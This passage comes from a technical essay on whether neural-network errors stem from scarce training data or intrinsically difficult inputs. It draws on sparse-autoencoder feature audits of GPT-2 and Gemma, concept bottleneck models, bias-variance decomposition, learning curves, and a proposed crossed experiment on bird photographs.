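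At that rarity, each feature appeared in few training batches, so the network had few chances to separate it from the others. This lack of examples is close to the coverage explanation, though anyone who stopped training at 1,500 steps would have blamed a lack of space. When a rare feature overlaps with unrelated ones, the cause may therefore be scarce training data, even if the overlap looks like a fixed property of the network.

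### GPT-2 and "the keys"

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, examined a feature with an unusually strong link to failure. They tested GPT-2 on 300 prompts of the form "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". The prompts varied the names, the place and which of eight objects was given. GPT-2 completed 239 correctly. The researchers ran its activations through an SAE with 24,576 features and looked for features that were more active on the 61 failures.

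The feature with the largest difference had an automatically generated label about cryptographic keys. It was active on 42 of the failures and only 3 of the successes, and was nearly inactive on prompts that did not contain "the keys". GPT-2 failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with that phrase (93.3%) and on only 7.5% of the others. The obvious explanation was that the word had activated the wrong meaning of "key" and that this had disrupted how the model finds the right name.

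Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested whether the feature caused the failures by removing its contribution at every token of the 45 prompts. GPT-2's accuracy fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three correct prompts to two. If this feature alone had caused the failures, removing it should have corrected most of them.

They then trained simple classifiers to predict failure. A classifier using the 100 SAE features most strongly linked to success or failure reached an AUROC of 0.927, and one using the model's raw activations reached 0.929, so the SAE added nothing to the prediction. The "keys" feature alone reached 0.839, and checking whether the prompt contains the word "keys" would give practically the same, 0.838.

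Finally, the researchers regenerated the prompts with different random seeds, for five sets in all. GPT-2 failed on at least 75% of the "keys" prompts in every set, but the original feature ranked first in only one. This instability differs from the one Paulo and Belrose found, because the SAE stayed the same and only the prompts changed. In the original set, the ten highest-ranking features had nearly equal scores, and they included the features that ranked first in the other sets. Several features probably respond to the same phrase, and small differences between the prompts determine which one ranks highest.

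That would also explain why removing one of them had no effect, since the rest would still carry the information. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi consider this possibility and two others: the damage may have happened in an earlier layer, or the feature may respond to the word without affecting the answer.

The case provides little evidence about training coverage. The feature was nearly inactive on most of the test prompts, but it fired on 15% of them because the researchers chose "the keys" as one of eight objects. That rate doesn't show how often the feature fires on GPT-2's training data, and "keys" is a common English word.

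Ambiguity may explain the failures better. Keys, unlike drinks, are usually keys to something, so "John gave the keys to" can naturally continue with "the car". The scoring accepted only the other person's name, so it would have counted this continuation as a failure. Reading GPT-2's answers to the 42 prompts would show whether this happened.

### Changing features in multiple-choice questions

*From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger audit of two small Google models, Gemma 3 1B and 4B, using questions from eight datasets. Multiple-choice questions can produce many misleading correlations. For example, a feature may predict errors only because it responds to the letter of the correct option and the model does badly when that letter is D. The researchers therefore presented each question in three layouts and with the answers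 in several orders.

They scored every feature on how strongly it depended on the correct letter, the layout, the order of the answers, and the topic or length of the text. They rejected features that ranked in roughly the top fifth on any of these. This and other requirements, such as being active on at least 100 prompts, left 2,205 of 81,304 candidates. They then chose 55 that predicted the model's behaviour and whose directions seemed likely to affect its choice of answer.

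This screening could remove features that cause errors. For example, a model may favour option A because of a feature for the letter A, which the screening would tend to remove. The results therefore mostly concern features that respond to something other than format.

The researchers changed one feature at a time, setting it to zero or to its average, or raising it by one of three amounts. They did the same to randomly chosen active features. The table combines changes made in the question text and in the answer options. The margin is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the best wrong one.

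| Result | Selected features | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of the change in margin | 0.187 | 0.146 |
| Share of wrong answers corrected | 0.189% | 0.058% |
| Corrections | 35 | 8 |
| Right answers made wrong | 36 | 13 |
| Combinations of feature and prompt with a correction | 14 of 8,256 | 8 of 5,709 |

Changing the selected features corrected wrong answers about three times as often as changing random ones, a statistically significant difference. But it also spoiled about as many answers as it corrected. The researchers tried all five changes on each combination of feature and prompt, so one susceptible prompt could produce several corrections. When each combination is counted only once, the advantage shrinks further, with correction rates of 0.17% for the selected features and 0.14% for the random ones.

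The same change to a feature could also favour the right answer in one layout or answer order and a wrong answer in another. If a feature represented a specific mistake, changing it should have an effect in the same direction however the options are arranged. At the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers, changing the selected features had less effect on the margin than changing random ones.

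The features selected in this audit were rare, typically firing on only about 0.13% of its prompts at that last token, and the random features were about equally rare. Nourbakhsh and colleagues also adapted HalluSAE, an existing method for detecting false statements, whose features typically fired on 58% of prompts. Changing those common features moved the margin about eleven times as far as changing the selected ones, but it did not reliably correct more answers. Of HalluSAE's features, 95.5% failed the screening for format and topic. So in these two models, rare features that helped to predict errors seldom determined whether an error occurred.

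### What removing a feature can show

Removing a feature from a running model is called ablation. If aᵢ is the feature's activation and dᵢ is its direction in the SAE's decoder, the researcher replaces the layer's activations h with

h′ = h − aᵢdᵢ

and lets the rest of the network continue from there. If the wrong answer stays, the feature probably did not carry the error, at least on its own and in that layer.

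This inference depends on the feature being active. Bal found SAE features whose directions matched a known property almost perfectly but which never fired when the property was present. In the small network, two properties pointed in exactly opposite directions, and the SAE had learned one feature for both. The feature fired for one property and stayed at zero for the other, so removing it could not affect the second. This happened for 2 of 22 properties in a well-trained SAE. In a GPT-2 SAE, one of the seven features that Bal matched to a concept also never fired for that concept.

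Other features may also carry the same information, as probably happened with "the keys". Removing a whole group of features at once, as Patel and colleagues did with 55 in Llama, partly solves this problem.

Even a reliable null result does not refute the coverage explanation. In the scam filter example, the rare feature's weight was about 0.45 after ten updates. Suppose a scam message also contains common features of ordinary mail, which together contribute −2 to the score that the filter converts into a probability.

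| Weight of the rare feature | Total score | Probability of a scam |
|---|---|---|
| 0, with the feature removed | −2 | 12% |
| 0.45, after 10 updates | −1.55 | 18% |
| 4.6, after 1,000 updates | 2.6 | 93% |

The filter misses the scam whether or not the researcher removes the feature, because the feature points to the right answer but its weight is too small to overcome the other evidence. Scarce training data is still the whole reason for the error, since a thousand updates on distinct examples would have corrected it. Scarcity can also cause errors through weights unrelated to the rare feature, such as those that give the common features so much influence.

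The null result that Patel and colleagues found for features linked only to errors fits either explanation, because the difficulty explanation also predicts a null result.

A positive result shows that the feature takes part in the error, but not why it leads to the wrong answer. Suppose a feature for pensions fired on only ten training messages, eight of which happened to be scams. The filter learns to treat pensions as suspicious and flags an honest letter from a pension fund. Removing the feature corrects the error, and so would more examples. Now suppose the network answers "bird" for the grainy picture of a car that activates a "feathers" feature. Removing the feature may correct this error too, but more photographs of feathers would not help, because the network already learned from thousands of photographs that feathers belong to birds.

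Researchers also need to remove random features for comparison. In the Gemma audit, changing randomly chosen features produced eight corrections. Without that control, all 35 corrections from the selected features would have looked meaningful.

Switching a feature on gives weaker evidence that it takes part in an error than switching it off. Removing Bal's silent features had no effect, but forcing them on in the right direction strongly changed the network's output for the property they matched. Ferrando and colleagues showed that increasing the activation of the feature for unknown names can interfere with recalling a fact, but this doesn't establish how often the feature interferes when the model fails on its own.

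### Misread concepts and rare combinations

Errors are easier to locate in a network built for that purpose. A concept bottleneck model first estimates a list of named concepts, such as a bird's size or the colour of its wings, and then computes its answer from those estimates alone. If the answer is wrong, the model either estimated a concept incorrectly or computed the wrong answer from correct estimates.

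In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) use this structure to sort errors. They change the concept estimates one at a time to find those that most affect the model's wrong answers, then group errors with similar estimates. In one test, the model had to add two handwritten digits from 0 to 3. The researchers coloured 90% of the pairs of 1s red, so uncoloured pairs of 1s were rare. Their method found a group of errors on exactly those rare pairs, in which the model read both digits correctly but got the sum wrong. In another group, the model misread a 3 on the right as a 2, and so answered 5 instead of 6.

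Intrinsic difficulty can't explain the errors on the uncoloured 1s, because the two digits determine the sum and the model had recognised both. The fault was in the step from concepts to answer. Konforti and colleagues attribute such errors to combinations that are rare in training. The model may also have learned a shortcut, as with the blond men in CelebA, that red means a sum of 2. More uncoloured examples should help with either problem.

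The cause of the misread 3s is harder to identify. Some people write a 3 that looks like a 2, and the picture may not contain enough information to tell which digit they meant. Or the style may be legible but rare in the training data. The method shows which concept the model got wrong, but not whether scarcity or difficulty was responsible.

Correctly read concepts rule out difficulty only if they are enough to determine the answer. In CelebA, the researchers had a model infer a person's sex from 39 other attributes, and one group of errors was men with blond hair and without a big nose. Such men made up about 1.5% of the data, while women with the same two attributes made up 22%. The researchers again blame the rare combination. But anyone who knew only these two attributes should guess "woman" and would be wrong about every such man, however many examples they had studied. Other attributes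 may settle some of these cases, but in the rest the error comes from missing information, even though the combination is also rare.

The method needs training data with labels for every relevant concept, which few datasets have. It also relies on all the information passing through the concepts, but in an ordinary network most of the information bypasses any single SAE feature. Still, the uncoloured 1s show a kind of scarcity that R(x) would miss, because the digit 1 and the absence of red were each common but rarely occurred together.

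## How one study could separate the two explanations

The retraining experiments changed training coverage, and the experiments with typos and edited questions changed input difficulty. None of them changed both while recording which internal features were active. A single study could do this, and it would show how many errors each cause produces.

### Crossing coverage with difficulty

Suppose researchers want a network to name the bird in a photograph. They choose 30 kinds of bird and train the network from scratch, because a pretrained one may already have seen thousands of photographs of a bird that is meant to be scarce. In each training run, ten kinds get 10 photographs each, ten get 100 and ten get 1,000. The researchers rotate the amounts between runs, so that after three runs every kind has had each amount once. This keeps birds that are hard to identify from always being the scarce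 ones.

The rotation also keeps the training set at 11,100 photographs, which matters because a group's error can depend on the total amount of data as well as on the amount from that group. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues fitted curves with a separate term for each in *Representation Matters* (2021). In a small set of animal and vehicle pictures, only the amount of data from the group seemed to affect its error, but for book reviews both amounts did.

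The study uses the same test photographs throughout, 30 of each kind and 900 in all. Each has a clear version and an ambiguous version, and the ambiguous versions are blurred enough that bird experts get about a quarter of them wrong. Three levels of coverage and two of difficulty make six combinations, or cells. The researchers also blur half of the training photographs of every kind. Otherwise, blurred herons would be scarce in the training data as well as hard to recognise, which is the same problem that makes typos a doubtful test of difficulty.

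Each run uses new starting weights and a new draw of training photographs. If every network trained on the same ten heron photographs, all of them might learn the same coincidental feature, such as reeds in the background. Ten rotations, or 30 runs, would show how much the results vary.

Wizgall and colleagues came close to this design. Their artificial tasks crossed four patterns of noise with two levels of coverage, but they did not look at internal features.

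### What each explanation predicts

In an invented example, let the error rate in a cell be

error = c + a/√n,

where n is the number of training photographs of that kind of bird, c is the error floor and a sets how much error scarcity adds. The table gives each error rate, followed in brackets by the part that more examples would remove and the floor.

| Test inputs | 10 examples | 100 examples | 1,000 examples |
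|---|---|---|---|
| Clear (c = 0.03, a = 0.6) | 22.0% (19.0 + 3) | 9.0% (6.0 + 3) | 4.9% (1.9 + 3) |
| Ambiguous (c = 0.25, a = 0.6) | 44.0% (19.0 + 25) | 31.0% (6.0 + 25) | 26.9% (1.9 + 25) |
| Hard but learnable (c = 0.03, a = 1.2) | 40.9% (37.9 + 3) | 15.0% (12.0 + 3) | 6.8% (3.8 + 3) |

If scarcity caused all the errors, the error rate would fall as examples were added and would be the same for clear and ambiguous photographs at each level of coverage. If difficulty caused all of them, ambiguous photographs would have a higher error rate, but adding examples would not lower it. In the first two rows, both causes contribute to the errors, and their effects add up. Ambiguity raises the error rate by 22 points at every level of coverage, and going from 10 examples to 1,000 lowers it by 17 points for both kinds of photograph.

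Even for ambiguous photographs, scarcity accounts for 43% of the errors with 10 training examples, but only 7% with 1,000. The share of errors due to each cause can therefore differ between networks for the same kind of input.

The inputs in the last row are hard only in that they take more examples to learn. When a doubles, the network needs four times as many examples to reduce the removable error to the same level. At 10 examples, the error rate for these inputs is 41%, close to the 44% for ambiguous inputs. At 1,000 examples, the rates are 7% and 27%. Researchers who studied only scarce kinds of input could not tell the two apart.

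Some hard inputs are learnable. *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026) describes a translation system that has to use the right specialist terms. Replacing easy training sentences with the same number of hard ones raised the share of correct terms from 78.7% to 89.9%. The gain was largest for translation into Russian, which was absent from the terminology training data.

### Bias, variance and noise

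Research on fairness has a more precise way to divide up errors. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's error rate into three parts. Noise is the Bayes error described earlier. Variance comes from differences between networks trained on different samples of data. Bias is the error that remains in the answer most of those networks agree on. When there are two possible answers, the expected error on one input is

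(2q − 1)N + B + sV.

N is the error rate of the best possible answer, and q is the share of training runs that give that answer. B is 0 if most runs give the best possible answer and 1 if they don't. V is the share of runs that differ from the majority answer. The sign s is +1 when B is 0 and −1 when B is 1, because differing from a wrong majority answer lowers the error.

A blurred photograph might have a 75% chance of showing a heron and a 25% chance of showing an egret. If eight of ten networks answer "heron", then N = 0.25, B = 0, V = 0.2 and q = 0.8. The expected error is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.2 = 35%, ten percentage points more than if all ten had answered "heron".

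Researchers can measure V by training the network repeatedly. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out that they usually cannot measure N or B, because both depend on the best possible answer. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022) applies the same split to image classifiers.

Variance, noise and bias don't correspond exactly to scarcity, difficulty and the model's own limits, because scarce data can also cause bias. After only ten updates, every copy of the scam filter described earlier would miss the same scams, so the variance would be zero. The crossed design can identify bias caused by scarcity because it shows whether the bias disappears at 1,000 examples.

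### Learning curves and error floors

Chen and colleagues dealt with the same problem by fitting a learning curve to each group:

error = αn^(−β) + δ.

The floor δ combines the noise with whatever bias would remain with unlimited data. In one test, a classifier trained on census records predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. It missed a larger share of high-earning women than of high-earning men. Raising the number of training records from 1,000 to 10,000 narrowed this gap by 40%, but the fitted curves suggested that a gap of about 4 points would remain with any number of records. For book reviews, more reviews of books by authors of the less represented gender might have closed the accuracy gap entirely.

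Floors are hard to estimate because, at realistic amounts of data, the removable part of the error tends to dominate the curve. For example, Rolf and colleagues fitted a floor of 0.41 stars of average error for reviews of history books. For fantasy books, their fitted floor was zero, with a standard deviation of 0.72. Alloula and colleagues found such curves so unstable that they fitted straight lines instead.

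Fitting a curve with three unknowns takes at least three levels of coverage, but three leave no way to check the fit, because the curve passes exactly through any three suitable points. In the invented example, measuring the last ambiguous cell with 900 photographs gives a standard error of 1.5 points. Moving the cell's measured value up or down by 1.5 points moves the estimated floor to 28% or 21%. This precision is enough to distinguish a floor of 25% from one of 3%, but not to conclude much more. *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (2026) fitted the same kind of curve to seven training sizes, with 11 to 30 repeats for each pairing of dataset and model, which took 11,536 training runs.

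The shape of a curve doesn't show its cause either. According to *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026), a long tail of rare situations and differences between learners both produce this kind of curve, with indistinguishable shapes. The evidence in the crossed study comes from deliberately assigning the amounts of data, and the curve only summarises the result.

A floor may also reflect the limits of the model. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) reports that adding the hardest mathematics problems to the training of small language models helped little. A model with 1.5 billion parameters did better on fairly hard problems when it trained only on easier ones. The problems have definite answers, so the inputs were not the cause. In the bird study, the network's floor can be compared with the experts' error rate on the blurred photographs. If the floor is 40% and the experts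 get 25% wrong, at least 15 points come from the network or its training method. Repeating the study with a larger network would show whether that part shrinks.

Even the noise depends on what information the model receives. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of using a house's price and floor area to predict whether it will sell within a month. Many houses with the same price and area have different outcomes. More sales records won't change that, but adding the location would explain much of the difference. Similarly, photographing the blurred birds with a sharper camera would reduce the noise, which adding more blurred photographs can't do.

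### How many test inputs the study needs

To tell an error rate of p₁ from one of p₂, each cell needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

test inputs. The figure 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For 20% against 15%, the answer is about 900.

This is manageable when researchers choose the property, as with the birds, but harder when they start from a rare feature found in an existing model. If the feature fires on one input in 10,000, they must run the model on about nine million inputs to find 900 that activate it. If only a third of those are ambiguous, they need about 27 million inputs to find 900 ambiguous ones. Running a small model on that many inputs is feasible, and people need to label only the inputs that activate the feature. But most of the test sets described earlier had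 a few thousand inputs, so a feature this rare would typically have fired on at most one input in each set.

High error rates make small differences harder to detect. In the example, going from 100 examples to 1,000 lowers the error by 4.1 points for both clear and ambiguous photographs. Detecting this takes about 600 clear photographs per cell but 1,900 ambiguous ones. The true requirement could be lower, because every network is tested on the same photographs and the researchers can compare the answers for each one. It could also be higher, because 30 photographs of herons have more in common than 30 photographs of different birds. More training runs help average out differences between networks but don't make up for having too few kinds of bird.

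### Which features are active in each cell

The researchers can tell from the error rates what causes the errors, but not whether rare features accompany them. To find out, they train several SAEs on each network. For each test photograph, they then score how rare the active features are, based on how often those features fire on that network's own training data.

Counted this way, a heron feature is almost bound to be rarer in a network trained on 10 herons than in one trained on 1,000, so that comparison proves little. Two of the cells are more informative:

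- Clear photographs of birds with 10 training examples show whether scarcity alone activates rare features. It may not, because a network that has hardly learned about herons may just activate its common features for storks.
- Ambiguous photographs of birds with 1,000 training examples show whether difficulty alone does so. The birds are well covered, so any excess of rare features over the clear versions of the same photographs must come from the blur.

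If rare features appear only in the cell with clear inputs and scarce training data, they are a useful sign of missing training data. If they appear only in the cell with ambiguous inputs and ample training data, they indicate difficult inputs, and collecting more examples won't help much. If they appear in both, a rare feature on its own doesn't identify the cause of an error.

The researchers should also compare right and wrong answers within each cell, where coverage is the same and difficulty is roughly the same. If rare features are still linked to errors there, the reason could be remaining differences in difficulty, since blurring makes some photographs harder to recognize than others. The features could also contribute to the errors, and ablating them would test this.

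The SAEs are the study's weak point because they tend to miss very rare features, as *SynthSAEBench* (2026) also notes. The heron feature could be absent in exactly the cells where it matters. Each SAE should therefore train on activations from one separate set of photographs that shows every kind of bird equally often. The amount of data and the sampling method should be the same for every SAE, because Ghosh and colleagues found that choosing varied activations instead of random ones also changes an SAE's quality.

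There is already some evidence that coverage changes a network's internal features. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to turn commands such as "jump twice" into actions. Each training set contained 100,000 examples but covered between 4% and 80% of the possible commands. Networks with low coverage did worse on new commands and grouped concepts by role, placing actions near other actions, while those with higher coverage spread concepts out more evenly. Within a network, errors were more common on commands whose concepts pointed in similar directions, and command length did not explain this. An error can thus come from overlap between two familiar features, which a rarity score would not detect, so the crossed study should also record overlap.

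### Cheaper checks first

A developer with a failing model rarely needs the full study. Several easier checks can show sooner which explanation applies, and the table lists them from least to most effort.

| Check | Result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Relabel | Recorded labels are wrong | Correcting the labels |
| Relabel | Experts can't agree or can't tell | Letting the model abstain, or getting better inputs |
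| Match | Errors remain more common on rare inputs of equal difficulty | Testing extra data |
| Fine-tune | Targeted examples help more than random ones | Collecting more of those examples |
| Retrain | Errors fall steadily with coverage | Collecting data on a large scale |
| Retrain | Errors stay high although experts find the inputs easy | Changing the model |

Experts relabel a few hundred inputs blind, which requires no computing. The sample includes inputs the model got right as well as ones it got wrong, and inputs with common features as well as ones with rare features.

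Where the experts can't tell, letting the network abstain may reduce errors more than extra data would. Suppose a fifth of the bird photographs are ambiguous and the network has been trained on 1,000 examples of each kind. Its overall error rate is 9.3%. Another 9,000 examples of each kind would lower this to 8.0%. If the network instead declines to answer on the ambiguous photographs, its error rate on the rest is 4.9%, though a person then has to deal with those it declined. This assumes that the network can recognise the ambiguous ones.

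Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, describe a matching method that doesn't require retraining the model. One of their models, trained on data from West Virginia, predicted employment with 70% accuracy there but only 61% in Maryland. They train a second classifier to tell which dataset a record comes from, and use the records it can't place as a shared basis for comparison. They then split the drop in accuracy into three parts: more of the familiar but hard cases, a changed relation between inputs and answers, and poor results on cases that were rare or absent in training. The method also works on a network's internal features instead of the raw inputs. But a case that was rare in training may also be hard, so a large third part is a reason to test extra data but doesn't prove that it will help.

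The fine-tuning check depends heavily on how "targeted" examples are defined. Nakaya, Higuchi and Ishida (2026), in *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors*, compared ways of choosing training images for a small object detector, using everyday photographs and street scenes. Choosing images for their rare internal features led to scores 0.4 to 1.0 points lower than choosing at random in all four main comparisons, where scores were about 12 to 16. With longer training on the street scenes, the two methods gave equal scores.

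The detector made more mistakes on the rare images. In one matched step on the street scenes, it made about 86 errors per image on images chosen for rarity, compared with 83 on images chosen by a method that predicts which errors matter most for the score. Yet training on the rare images produced the worse detector. Nakaya and colleagues used only two pairs of random seeds, and the detector may have needed more training to benefit from the rare images. Still, the result is a reason not to collect data just because an input activates rare features, even when the model gets that input wrong.

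Retraining comes last because it is expensive. It is worth doing when the fine-tuning result is unclear or when a large data collection effort depends on the answer. A developer can begin with the two most informative cells, which are clear inputs with few examples and ambiguous inputs with many, and add the other four if both show substantial errors.
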